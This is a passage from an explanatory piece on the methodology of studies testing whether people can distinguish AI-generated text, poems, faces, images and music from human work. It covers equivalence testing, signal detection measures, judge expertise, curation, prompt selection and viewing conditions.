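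A judge can have a hit rate below 50% and still discriminate, as the trusting judge does at 40%. The 28% hit rate for translations in Ramos could reflect reversed labels or only a reluctance to answer "machine".

### "No significant difference" is not "no difference"

Many claims that people can't tell AI-generated work from human work are based on a non-significant test. Researchers compare accuracy with 50%, find a p-value above 0.05, and conclude that people were guessing. But a p-value above 0.05 can mean either that there is no difference worth caring about or that the study was too small to find one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) describe confusing the two as one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*.

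If a study collects 80 independent judgements and 40 are correct, the 95% interval is 50% ± 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 80), or about ±11 points. True accuracy could easily be 40% or 60%. If it were 60%, a study of this size would fail to find a significant difference from 50% nearly two times in three. Several of the small studies in Ramos's review have this problem, and the statement that 45 mental health clinicians "could not distinguish" AI advice from expert advice comes with a p-value of 0.27.

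An equivalence test checks whether accuracy is close enough to 50% for the difference not to matter. The researchers first set a margin within which they would regard any difference as negligible, for example 5 percentage points. They then run two one-sided tests, one against an accuracy of 45% or lower and one against an accuracy of 55% or higher. If they can reject both, they can conclude that the difference from 50% is negligible for their purpose. In practice, they can check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 45% and 55%.

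| Judgements | Correct | 90% interval | Significantly different from 50%? | Within 5 points of 50%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 50% | 41–59% | No | Not established |
| 900 | 50% | 47–53% | No | Yes |
| 900 | 60% | 57–63% | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 52% | 51–53% | Yes | Yes |

Many papers would report both of the first two rows as "no significant difference". The last row shows that a very large study can find an ability that is real but too small to matter by the chosen margin.

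Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives a formula for the number of observations needed. A right-or-wrong answer has a standard deviation of about 50 points when accuracy is near 50%, so a 5-point margin is 0.1 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of passing the test when true accuracy is exactly 50%, the number of judgements is

(1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 857

Lakens's table gives a sample size of 1,713 per group for comparing two groups, and comparing one group with a fixed value takes half as many. With 80 judgements, researchers would have the same chance of passing the test only if they set the margin at about 16 points. That margin would extend to 66% accuracy, which few people would call guessing.

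The 857 judgements also have to be independent, which they usually aren't. If each work receives m judgements, and r is the correlation between different people's judgements of the same work, the required number grows by a factor of roughly 1 + (m − 1) × r. In the GPT-4 part of the study by Zhao and colleagues, 1,904 people gave one judgement each, but they judged only 119 pairs of texts, so each pair received 16 judgements. If r were 0.1, the factor would be 2.5, and a 5-point equivalence test would need about 2,150 judgements. Repeated judgements by the same person increase the required number further. The 5,200 judgements in the study by Högemann and colleagues are equivalent to about 197 independent ones, far fewer than the 857 needed.

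No single margin is correct for every study. A difference of 5 points might not matter to a company that wants to know whether customers will notice a synthetic voice, but it could matter to a platform where people make millions of such judgements a day. Tomek and colleagues recommend that researchers state the margin prominently and justify it. Fixing it before seeing the data matters because almost any non-significant result becomes "equivalent" if the margin is wide enough.

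Some studies of AI-written news already work this way, although they test ratings instead of detection. *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (2024) uses a margin of 0.20 on a five-point scale. The difference between AI-generated and human-written news was 0.009 points for credibility and 0.164 points for future reading. Neither difference was statistically significant, but only credibility passed the equivalence test. The study therefore supports the claim that readers find the two about equally credible, but it doesn't settle whether they differ on future reading.

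### Averages that cancel

An average near 50% can also combine results well above and well below it. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had people rate news texts on a slider from "human" to "machine". They found no significant difference between the average ratings of AI texts and human texts (p = 0.38) and concluded that people cannot tell the two apart.

The sample had far too few human texts to support that conclusion. About 98% of the texts were by AI, so only around 46 of the 2,318 judgements would have concerned human texts. The difference in ratings is therefore uncertain by roughly ±0.3 standard deviations, three times the margin in the equivalence test above. Adding thousands of judgements of AI texts would barely reduce that uncertainty.

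A few months later, *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) split the AI articles by whether their content was true. People identified 44.6% of the true articles as AI-generated and 58.6% of the false ones. This 14-point gap suggests that people were more willing to attribute a story to AI when it was false. The midpoint of the two rates, about 52%, hides that difference and looks like guessing.

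This does not show that readers could recognise AI writing. Both figures are hit rates, so the paper is wrong to describe 44.6% as below chance. Readers may have used falsehood as a sign of AI, in which case they would also have been more suspicious of false stories written by people. To find out, the researchers would need enough true and false human-written articles to calculate a false alarm rate for each.

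The two papers almost certainly analyse overlapping data. They cite the same archived dataset. The later paper's counts of judgements for each AI model add up to 2,355, and the degrees of freedom in the earlier paper's comparison of models imply the same total. But the earlier paper reports only 2,318 judgements altogether. It also reports that 1,054 participants each rated at least five texts, which would require at least 5,270 judgements.

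*Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), a still earlier paper from the same platform, has 918 judgements from 154 people. It reports the same correlations between accuracy and familiarity with fake news (0.35 for source and 0.29 for authenticity) as *Can Humans Tell?*, which has more than twice the data. The three papers should therefore count as one body of evidence, not three replications.

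The 44.6% and 58.6% figures also call for caution. *Interrupting the Chain* gives an overall figure of 58.4% for AI articles, which fits the other two only if almost 99% of those articles were false. It also counts any slider value of 0.5 or more as "machine", although *Eroding the Truth-Default* lists 0.5 as the value for "no choice". Unless the researchers removed such answers, someone who never touched the slider on an AI article would be counted as having detected it.

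GPT-4's results as a judge are a clearer example of cancellation, because its d′ values for the two questions average to −0.16. The average alone suggests that GPT-4 was almost unable to separate the two sources, but it was responding strongly to length. An overall average also hid the wide gap between image generators in the study by Högemann and colleagues.

Differences between judges can also cancel out in the average. Suppose half the judges are right 80% of the time and the other half, who have the labels reversed, are right 20% of the time. Their average is 50%, the same as guessing, but their individual scores would be more spread out. If each person judges 20 works and everybody is guessing, the standard deviation between people should be about 11 points, and roughly 96% of people should score from 30% to 70%. In the mixed group, the standard deviation would be about 31 points. Researchers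 can run the same check on works. If 50 people judge each work and everybody is guessing, the share of "AI" answers should have a standard deviation of about 7 points between works.

### What a sound study would need

Deezer had enough participants to avoid most of these problems. It could have drawn each listener's three tracks at random from a pool of 1,000 songs, half of them by AI, and given each song 27 listeners. Even if judgements of the same song had a correlation of 0.1, the results would be about as informative as 7,500 independent judgements, or somewhat fewer because each listener would judge three songs. That is enough for an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points.

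A sound study would fix the margin and the scoring rule beforehand and publish the exact question, including whether people could answer "don't know". It would also publish how many people heard each song and how many called it AI. Readers could then calculate the hit rate, the false alarm rate and d′, and see whether a few songs accounted for the result. They would also need each listener's anonymized answers to check for judges who cancel each other out.

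## Check who judged and whether a better judge could tell

One judge may easily tell apart works that another can't. In a 2024 experiment, 1,634 people couldn't tell ChatGPT's poems from poems by well-known poets, but a short rule about rhyme and stanza form sorts about 88% of the same poems correctly. A finding that people can't tell the difference therefore depends partly on who judged, and it leaves open whether a more experienced reader, a trained one or a computer program could.

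### The best score any judge could reach

Suppose poems come in only three forms, and an AI model and a group of human poets use those forms at different rates.

| Form | Share of AI poems | Share of human poems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rhymed four-line stanzas | 80% | 20% |
| Sonnets | 10% | 10% |
| Free verse | 10% | 70% |

A judge who sees only a poem's form does best by answering "AI" for four-line stanzas and "human" for free verse. Either answer works equally well for sonnets, because AI and humans write them equally often. If the judge calls sonnets human, the hit rate is 80% and the false alarm rate is 20%, so with equal numbers of AI and human poems, the judge is right 80% of the time.

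The total variation distance between two sources is the largest gap between the hit rate and the false alarm rate that any method of judging could achieve. Here it is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Half the sum of the absolute differences in the three rows gives the same number, (0.6 + 0 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.6. The distance is 0 if the two sources are equally likely to produce each work, and 1 if no work could come from both.

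With equal numbers of each kind, accuracy depends only on the gap between the two rates:

accuracy = ½ × hit rate + ½ × (1 − false alarm rate) = ½ + ½ × (hit rate − false alarm rate)

No judge's gap can exceed the distance, so

best possible accuracy = ½ + ½ × total variation distance

When a judge can tell two sources apart, the judge's accuracy gives a minimum distance between them. Apart from sampling error, 80% accuracy means a distance of at least 0.6. A judge's failure doesn't give a maximum distance. Someone who judged these poems only by subject would score 50% when both sources cover the same subjects, even though the distance was still 0.6. An equivalence test can show that certain judges' accuracy is within 5 points of 50%, but not that other judges would do as badly.

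Cryptography depends on it being possible for two sources to differ greatly without anyone being able to tell. A standard cipher can stretch a secret key of 256 random bits into a million bits that no known program can tell from a million coin flips. Yet the distance between the two sources is almost exactly 1, the maximum, because the cipher can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. A judge with unlimited time could check whether a given sequence was one of them.

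Judges can also become more accurate when they see more work from the same source. If a reader labels single essays correctly 60% of the time, the bell-curve model from signal detection theory implies about 79% accuracy with ten independent essays from the same source, provided the reader combines the evidence well. A teacher with a year of a student's writing is in a better position to judge than a study participant who sees one page.

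Nobody knows the full range of what a language model or a group of poets might write, so researchers can't directly calculate the distance between the two. They can only raise the lower limit on that distance by finding better judges.

### Porter and Machery's poems

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (2024) compared five lesser-known poems by each of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, with five short poems that ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, wrote in each poet's style. Each participant learned the name of one poet, read that poet's five poems and the five imitations in random order, and labelled each poem as human or AI. Participants were correct in 46.6% of 16,340 judgements.

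That score is low enough to show that readers were responding to a real difference but reversing the labels, though it doesn't suggest that the difference is large. An accuracy of 46.6% means the hit rate was about 0.07 below the false alarm rate, so the readers' answers alone establish a distance of at least about 0.07.

In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, found a much larger difference in the same poems. He proposed calling a poem AI-generated if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. This rule is right about 43 of the 49 AI poems he considered (87.8%) and 44 of the 50 human ones (88%). The six human poems it gets wrong are one by Allen Ginsberg and the five real Shakespeare sonnets. The rule labels 87.8% of the AI poems and 12% of the human poems as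 AI-generated, so for these poems the distance is at least about 0.76 (0.878 − 0.12).

Davis left out one AI poem because ChatGPT had reproduced the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, so no judge could have told it from Chaucer's text.

The rule would not have helped participants who were assigned Shakespeare, because all ten of the poems they read were sonnets. For the other nine poets, it correctly labels 82 of 89 poems (92%).

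Davis devised the rule after reading the poems, which makes its score less impressive than it looks. Anyone who tries enough rules on 99 poems will eventually find one that separates them, even if the two sources don't differ. Davis also applied the rule to the 702 poems in an anthology of English verse, and it classified about 85% of them correctly. Those poems are all by people, so this tests only the false alarm rate, which rises from 12% to 15%. With that higher rate, the distance would still be about 0.73. The hit rate has had no comparable test, though Davis says he had found similar features in ChatGPT's verse in his own experiments earlier that year.

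Porter and Machery's own figures give some independent support. For a different analysis, they recorded whether every line of a poem rhymed, and found that this was true of 89% of the AI poems and 40% of the human ones. A reader who answered "AI" whenever every line rhymed, and "human" otherwise, would have been right about 75% of the time.

They think participants made these mistakes because they misread their own preferences. Participants expected to like human poems more, but they found the AI poems easier to follow, liked them better, and took this as a sign that a person had written them. When participants explained their answers, they wrote some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about AI poems. Davis agrees that participants had a mistaken idea of what AI poetry looks like, and expects that they would have scored very high after seeing five labelled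 examples of each kind.

Experience with poetry made no measurable difference to participants' accuracy, but about 90% of them read poetry a few times a year or less. The study therefore provides almost no evidence of how accurate poets, editors or scholars would be.

Newer models have also long since replaced GPT-3.5 and can follow instructions about metre and form much more closely, so neither the 46.6% nor the 0.76 applies to their poems. The paper's title would be accurate if it said that GPT-3.5's poems were indistinguishable to occasional readers of poetry.

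### People who edit AI text for a living

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, tried to find out how well the best human judges can detect AI-generated text. They collected 150 non-fiction articles from American newspapers and magazines and had AI models write a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle. Freelancers then read the 300 articles one at a time, in five rounds of 60, judged whether a human or an AI wrote each one, and explained every answer.

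The first round began with five people. Four had never used a language model or did not use one for writing. They labeled 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human articles as AI-generated, but were confident in their answers. The fifth edited AI-generated text every day and made almost no mistakes.

Russell and colleagues then looked for more people like the fifth. They recruited ten people who had a professional background in writing or editing and often used language models, and gave them five articles that most of the original group had got wrong. Five of the ten labelled at least four articles correctly, which about one person in five would do by guessing. Those five went on to the rest of the first round, where four met the 90% accuracy requirement. These four and the original editor made up the group of five "experts".

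| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, told to evade detection | False alarms, all rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% | 7% |
| Annotator 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% | 12% |
| Annotator 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% | 2% |
| Annotator 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Annotator 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 1% |
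| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0% |

The columns named after AI models give the share of AI articles that each expert identified. The majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles.

The first column partly reflects selection, because the researchers required a high score on those articles to join the group. The majority vote was also right about 239 of the other 240 articles, which were new to everyone, so selection can't explain the result. The paper's title makes frequent use sound sufficient, but of the eleven people with the right background (counting the original editor), only five qualified.

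The majority vote is also much more accurate than a typical member of the group. Individual experts were right 79% to 96% of the time. Five judges who are each right 90% of the time would reach 99% by voting, if their mistakes were unrelated. Voting helps weak judges far less. Under the same condition, five who are each right 55% of the time would reach only 59%, and they would gain nothing if they all made the same mistakes.

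The experts' mistakes probably had little in common because they looked for different things. One focused on whether quotations sounded natural and another on how an article flowed. Only Annotator 1 noticed the names AI models give invented people, although 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles contained an "Emily" or a "Sarah". The non-experts read too much into fancy words, treating any of them as a sign of AI, and they mistook correct grammar for a sign of a human author.

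Someone who can spot one model's writing may miss the next model's. Annotator 3, a copyeditor who used ChatGPT daily, did well in the first three rounds but then caught only 5 of the 30 articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. This annotator took contractions and slang as evidence of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. In the final round, the researchers gave o1-pro a guide to the clues the experts had described and told it to avoid them. Annotator 3 caught none of those articles, while the other four annotators still caught between 87% and 100%.

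### Specialists in nine languages

Wang and colleagues also recruited people likely to do well. Their 19 annotators were researchers or students in language technology who had worked with AI-generated text, and they judged texts in their native languages. The average accuracy of 87.6% covers a very wide range:

| Texts | Task | Annotators | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic dialect tweets | One text at a time | 1 | 50.1% |
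| Vietnamese Wikipedia | Pairs | 1 | 50.7% |
| Kazakh Wikipedia | Pairs | 2 | 79.7% |
| Russian academic summaries | One text at a time | 1 | 80.0% |
| Japanese news | Pairs | 2 | 86.4% |
| Chinese student essays | Pairs, with neither, one or both human | 3 | 97.0% |
| English peer reviews | Pairs | 1 | 99.8% |
| Russian news | Pairs | 1 | 100% |

In 17 of the 21 combinations of texts and task on the full list, annotators saw a human text and an AI text together and had to pick the human one. This is easier than judging a single text, because the judge can compare the two. Under the bell-curve model, someone who gets 87.6% of pairs right would get about 79% of single texts right. The average also counts small sets as much as large ones. Weighting each combination by its number of texts lowers the average to about 85%.

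Sixteen of the 21 combinations had only one annotator. A single Russian speaker picked the human article in all 300 pairs, which nobody could do by guessing. This is enough to show that a person could see differences between those AI articles and the human ones, but not to estimate how well Russian speakers, or even Russian-speaking researchers, do in general. A low score from one annotator is harder to interpret. One student's 50.7% on Vietnamese Wikipedia might reflect the texts or the student, and another reader might notice differences the student missed.

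The same reasoning applies to the two admissions assessors in Ramos's review who scored 97% and 99%. If they read more than a few statements, their scores are strong evidence that those AI-written statements were recognisable.

Wang and colleagues then asked the annotators to write new prompts to remove the giveaways they had noticed. The annotators' average accuracy fell to 72.5% on the 13 sets of texts they judged again. This was still well above chance, but the drop suggests that much of their advantage came from giveaways that a user can remove by changing the prompt.

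### Learning from feedback

Practice may help because readers find out when they are wrong, which rarely happens in ordinary life. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* with 254 Czech speakers, most of them young and university-educated. They had GPT-4o continue the beginnings of Czech texts in the same style. For each of 17 pairs, participants saw about 100 words of the AI's continuation beside about 100 words of the real one and said which a person had written. About half the participants learned after each answer whether it was right.

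The people who received feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others. These averages include the early pairs, so they understate what people had learned by the end. The group without feedback did not improve, but in the feedback group the fitted trend multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.05 with each pair. Over 17 pairs that would take somebody from 55% to about 74%, although the results for individual pairs scatter widely around the trend.

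Participants also said which text in each pair was easier to read, and their answers fit Porter and Machery's explanation of the poetry result. Without feedback, people's odds of being right were about eight times higher when the text they found easier was also the human one, apparently because they took easy reading as a sign of a human author. With feedback, the ratio fell to about three. Feedback also corrected misplaced confidence. Without it, the answers people were most sure of were right less than half the time.

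Jakesch and colleagues had given people the same kind of feedback on personal profiles, and accuracy stayed at about 51%. The two experiments differ in language, AI model and task, so it's hard to say why feedback improved accuracy in only one. Feedback can help only if AI and human writing differ in some recognisable way that recurs across texts, and very short profiles may contain few such differences.

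### Super-recognisers and AI faces

Super-recognisers are people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, and two research teams have tested whether they are also better at spotting AI-generated faces. *Too good to be true*, by Dunn, White and colleagues, compared 36 super-recognisers with 89 motivated volunteers and with a more typical sample. The super-recognisers outperformed the volunteers by 7% and the typical sample by 15%.

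Super-recognisers seem to have used a cue that other people miss. The AI faces were more average than real ones, meaning more symmetrical and closer to typical proportions. The more average a face was, the more likely super-recognisers were to call it AI-generated, but this was not true of the volunteers. Earlier researchers suggested that average faces feel familiar and so seem real to most people. If so, this is another case, like the poems, where everyone can perceive the difference but many people mistake a sign of AI for a sign of the real thing.

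But the advantage is modest. Some ordinary volunteers outscored some super-recognisers, according to ANU's press release about the research, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026).

In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) used faces from a newer generator, StyleGAN3, and got lower scores. In one experiment, participants saw a real and an AI-generated face side by side and tried to pick the AI one. New groups did the same task after about five minutes of training, which pointed out typical flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and gave feedback on ten practice faces.

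| | Without training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Super-recognisers | 54% | 64% |
| Ordinary participants | 42% | 48% |

The untrained super-recognisers scored 54%, which was not significantly different from guessing, while the ordinary participants scored 42%, significantly below it. So the ordinary participants' scores, though lower, are the clearest evidence from the untrained groups that the two kinds of face differ.

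ANU's press release says the super-recognisers' limited success suggests spotting AI faces is not easily taught, which seems to conflict with the gains after five minutes of training. Both could be right, because Gray and colleagues taught people to look for visible flaws, while Dunn's team had removed faces with obvious flaws beforehand. This kind of training will stop working once a generator stops making those mistakes.

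The press release also describes the faces as coming from the most advanced systems. According to Gray and colleagues, Dunn's team used StyleGAN2, which dates from about 2020. Neither experiment shows how super-recognisers would do with faces from the image generators most people use today.

### Whether experienced readers keep their advantage

The results for text don't show whether experienced readers can still spot writing by the models available in late 2026. The newest model in the study by Russell and colleagues, o1-pro, came out in December 2024, and Wang and colleagues used models from about the same period.

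The familiar signs of AI writing are changing. In *AI Tells*, an analysis by the marketing company Graphite, Druck (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses these signs 29% less often than human writers do. It uses em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT. A reader who still took em dashes as a sign of AI would tend to mistake human writing for the model's, and the reverse.

Other differences have persisted or grown. GPT-6 Astra describes what things are not at 12 times the rate of human writers, and Anthropic's Claude models make comparisons of the form "less X, more Y" at 82 times the human rate. These phrases are plain enough for a person to notice. Readers who work with current models every day would probably still do better than those who don't, though how much better is a guess. Annotator 3's results show how an experienced reader can lose the advantage. Annotator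 2, who had never used Claude and relied mainly on vocabulary, also did worse on Claude's articles. But three other experts who had never used Claude caught at least 97% of its articles, so some of what people learn from one model carries over to another.

Software can also check whether a difference exists. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best commercial detector, Pangram, had hit rates close to 100% and false alarm rates close to 0% on their texts. That puts the distance for those texts close to 1. A newer paper, *Frontier models need only one text*, compares general-purpose AI models with trained detectors on 36,427 documents and finds that the best general-purpose models recognise AI prose about as accurately as the detectors. These programs also count as judges, but their success doesn't show that a human reader could see the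 difference.

### Choosing judges to fit the claim

To support a claim about what the public can detect, a study must test a large sample of the people who would come across the works. Porter and Machery's participants were suitable for a claim about occasional readers of poetry. Five hand-picked editors would be the wrong judges for that claim, however accurate they were.

A claim that two kinds of work do not differ should be tested with the best judges available, because one judge who can reliably tell them apart is enough to refute it. A judge who guesses on 100 works, half of them by AI, is unlikely to get 61 or more right. But if 20 judges all guess, there is about a 30% chance that at least one of them will. Researchers who pick out their best judges therefore need to test them again on new works, as Russell and colleagues did.

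Researchers could repeat the poetry experiment with poetry editors and people who regularly write verse with current models. They could show these readers labelled examples, then test them on poems that neither the readers nor the researchers had used before. If all the readers failed, the result would support the claim that they could not tell, even with examples. The researchers should also publish the poems so that other people can try. Davis could test his rule because Porter and Machery had put all 100 poems online.

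## Check which works were shown and under what conditions

The image generator Stable Diffusion produced two pictures from the same prompt, and 37% of viewers recognised one as AI-generated while 83% recognised the other. A detection score therefore depends on which works the researchers showed. It also depends on what they showed alongside those works, how long people could look, and whether people knew AI might be involved.

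### Picking the most convincing images

Both pictures come from *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, a study by Negar Kamali and colleagues. The researchers made more than 3,000 images with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion, and kept 450 of the most realistic. These are curated works, meaning AI outputs that a person picked as the best or most convincing of several. In the main phase, 37,568 visitors to a public website judged whether these images and 149 real photographs were real or AI-generated, and they answered correctly about three quarters of the time.

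To measure the effect of curation, the researchers took 39 of the curated images, ran each prompt at least 11 more times, and put all 482 new images on the website. The curated images were harder to recognise than 84% of the new ones. For 18 of the 39 prompts, the curated image was harder to recognise than every new one. If the researchers had picked the 39 images at random, that would have happened for only about 3 prompts.

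| Viewers who recognised the curated image | Extra viewers who recognised new images from the same prompts |
| --- | --- |
| 30–50% | 31 points |
| 50–60% | 23 points |
| 60–70% | 11 points |
| 70–80% | 8 points |
| Over 80% | 4 points |

The top rows probably exaggerate the effect. An image that only 40% of viewers recognise is unusual, so new images from the same prompt would tend to be easier to recognise even if nobody had selected it. The curated images in the last row were unusually easy, so the new ones should likewise have been harder. The new ones were still 4 points easier, so the researchers' choices seem to have mattered.

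The exact size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers collected the judgements of the new images later, in a set with more obvious fakes. That may have changed how people answered, as it did in Lavan and colleagues' voice study.

Curation has a large effect because a generator's outputs vary widely. If one image in ten is convincing, someone who makes 12 has a 1 − 0.9¹² = 72% chance of getting at least one convincing image. They then have to recognise it, which takes time. Kamali and colleagues therefore think human curation limits how many convincing fakes anyone can produce. That limit may be weaker now, because an AI model could do some of the picking. Kim and colleagues found a model that recognised AI portraits about as accurately as people in their twenties.

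To get difficult images, Pavão took random photographs of men and women from a large collection of captioned web images, removing obvious celebrities and poor-quality pictures. He then gave each caption to Midjourney several times and kept the most realistic result, but he didn't select the photographs for how real they looked. Accuracy averaged 54% and ranged from 26% to 87% on individual images.

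He acknowledges the selection. He wanted to test people on the hardest cases, and he argues that people who share AI portraits online also choose their most realistic outputs. This is a good defence if the worry is forgers, who need only one convincing image. It is weaker if the question is what people see online, since many people who post AI images aren't trying to pass them off as photographs. Matthew Groh, who led the Northwestern research, said in Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025) that most AI images at the time were not photorealistic. He expected a flood of "AI slop" rather than convincing fakes.

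To find out how recognisable posted works are, a study has to collect some. *Echoes of Humanity* did this for music, taking its AI songs from a Reddit forum where users of the song generator Suno share what they have made. Those users had presumably discarded their worst songs, but nobody had chosen the songs to fool participants in an experiment.

### Selected and random poems

The cleanest experiment on selection, Köbis and Mossink's *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (2020), used GPT-2, a much older model. The researchers gave it the first two lines of poems by professional poets and had it write several versions of each. One group of readers saw the versions that the two researchers agreed were best, while another saw versions drawn at random from the same outputs. Each reader saw ten pairs of poems, one by a professional and one by GPT-2, and could earn €0.50 for identifying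 them correctly.

The 185 readers correctly told AI poems from human ones 65.5% of the time when the AI poems were random and 53.7% when they were selected. The generator, the opening lines and the reward were the same for both groups, so selection is by far the most likely reason for the 12-point difference. Selection also made the AI poems slightly more popular. People preferred the human poem in 67% of pairs with a random AI poem and 62% of pairs with a selected one.

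Readers of the random poems could clearly tell AI poetry from human poetry, although the paper's subtitle states that people "cannot differentiate" them. For the selected poems, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 58%, so those readers may also have had a slight ability to tell the difference.

Later models needed less human curation. Porter and Machery kept the first five poems that ChatGPT wrote in each poet's style, according to *People prefer AI poetry over Shakespeare*, a blog post about their study. Readers labelled the poems correctly only 46.6% of the time, and if the blog post is right, curation can't explain that result.

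### Choosing the prompt

Researchers can also select a prompt, which has much the same effect as selecting outputs. In Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, GPT-4.5 succeeded 73% of the time when instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang. It succeeded 36% of the time when given only some background information and a brief instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human.

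Jones and Bergen chose the successful prompt from five candidates after trying them on seven models. They argue that this doesn't undermine the result, because every AI system needs some instructions, and a model with none would fail by admitting that it is an AI. That seems right if the question is whether GPT-4.5 can pass. But we can't infer much from the 73% about how often people would mistake GPT-4.5 for a human when nobody has searched for a good persona.

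Prompts matter for images and poems as well. In the Northwestern study, when a curated image was hard to recognise as AI-generated, other images from the same prompt tended to be hard to recognise too (a correlation of 0.53). A request for a portrait of a blonde American woman on a university faculty produced difficult images, while a request for a Persian woman astronaut with her husband and two toddlers produced easy ones. Béchard, a novelist who tested GPT-4's poetry for a Harvard thesis, found that readers more often mistook its poems for human ones when the prompt set more constraints for the poem.

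### Subjects and visible faults

Kamali and colleagues also compared four types of scene:

| Scene | Accuracy on AI images | Accuracy on photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Portrait | 73% | 71% |
| One person, full length | 77% | 76% |
| Posed group | 76% | 77% |
| Candid group | 73% | 75% |

They conclude that complex scenes are easier to judge because they give a generator more chances to make a mistake. The results only partly support this, because viewers recognised AI images of candid groups, the most complex scenes, barely more often than AI portraits.

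This comparison leaves out images that more than 90% of viewers labelled correctly. Across the study, that rule removed 68 AI images but only 4 photographs. The researchers found it especially hard to avoid obvious faults in scenes other than portraits, so most of the removed images were probably complex scenes. If so, including them would have widened the gap.

The type of fault made less difference to the average. Among the 218 harder images that the researchers examined for faults, viewers were right 65% of the time when the image had a fault in anatomy, such as a malformed hand, or in style, such as waxy skin. They were right 64% of the time when it had an object that couldn't work, such as a guitar with slack strings. But images with unworkable objects were more likely to be very hard, with accuracy between 40% and 60%. About 33% of them were in this range, compared with 21% of those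 with faulty anatomy and 22% of those with faults in style.

People may not look at the objects in a picture. Participants mentioned anatomy in 61% of their comments and unworkable objects in 21%, although the researchers found unworkable objects in 59% of the images they examined and anatomical faults in 51%. A picture can contain several mistakes and still fool most viewers. One had faults in a woman's hand, her face, the table and the wall panels, and only 38% recognised it as AI-generated.

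### Time to look

After a participant had judged five images, the website randomly limited the viewing time for each further image to 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or set no limit. Accuracy was about 72% at one second and 77% at five seconds, for both AI images and photographs. Accuracy on AI images then rose to 80% at ten seconds and 82% at twenty, while accuracy on photographs stopped improving.

With one second to look, people beat guessing by about two thirds as much as they did with twenty. The extra time helped much more with some images than with others. Accuracy on one AI image rose from 27% at one second to 70% at twenty. Between one second and unlimited time, recognition of images containing objects that could not work improved by 18 percentage points, compared with 11 for images with faults in anatomy or style.

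Pavão also found that slower answers were more accurate, but his participants chose how long to look. Careful people may take longer and do better for other reasons, and an image with an obvious fault may get a quick answer. His data can't separate these effects from the benefit of looking longer, but the Northwestern study can because it set time limits at random.

Even when people see an image for one second in both places, a detection website is different from social media. The website's visitors had come to look for fakes and were shown the right answer after each image, so they could learn as they went.

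### Pairing similar works

In *Echoes of Humanity*, listeners were better at identifying the AI song when the two songs were alike. Among those who named one song as the AI's, 66% were right for the similar pairs and 53% for the random ones. Each random pair combined one of five AI songs with one of five human songs. Both sets had one song from each of five genres, so most of these pairs mixed genres. The similar pairs were ten fixed pairs of same-genre songs that software had rated as very similar.

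Listeners can more easily tell which of two songs is AI-generated when the songs are similar, because more of the differences they hear can be evidence of who made them. If one song is metal and the other is electronic pop, the pop song may sound more artificial whoever made it.

Suppose AI makes a song sound one point more artificial. In random pairs of one AI song and one human song, style differences make the gap between the two vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, and everything else adds variation with a standard deviation of 2. The total standard deviation is √(4² + 2²) ≈ 4.5, so the AI song sounds more artificial in 59% of pairs. If the styles match perfectly, the standard deviation falls to 2 and the figure rises to 69%, because the comparison is fairer, even though the AI songs sound exactly as artificial as before.

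Matching the AI and human works can also make a task harder, because it removes shortcuts. If all the AI songs in a study were pop and all the human ones were classical, listeners who noticed this could score 100% without hearing anything distinctive about AI music.

The evidence for the effect in this study is weaker than the two percentages make it look. Listeners could also answer that both songs were by AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell, and 43% of answers were one of these. If those answers count as wrong, only 34% of all answers were correct. The 53% and 66% therefore cover only listeners who picked one song, who may have had more basis for their answer than the rest.

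The two sets also contained different songs. The researchers randomised which pairs each person heard, but the AI songs in the similar pairs may still have been worse. When the analysis allowed for some pairs being easier than others, the effect of similarity was no longer significant at the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.10). A better test would play everyone the same AI song, paired with a similar human song for half the listeners and a random one for the rest.

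Outside an experiment, people rarely have a matched human version to compare with. Testing listeners on similar pairs helps establish whether they can hear any difference, but their scores probably overstate how often they would notice an AI song on a playlist.

### Warned and unwarned judges

In the chatbot study by Kober and colleagues, warned participants scored 85% and unwarned participants scored 52%. Ramos lists the sample as only 21 women. If each percentage came from 21 people, the 95% intervals would be about 65% to 95% for the warned participants and 32% to 71% for the unwarned. The warning probably helped, but the benefit could be much smaller or larger than 33 points.

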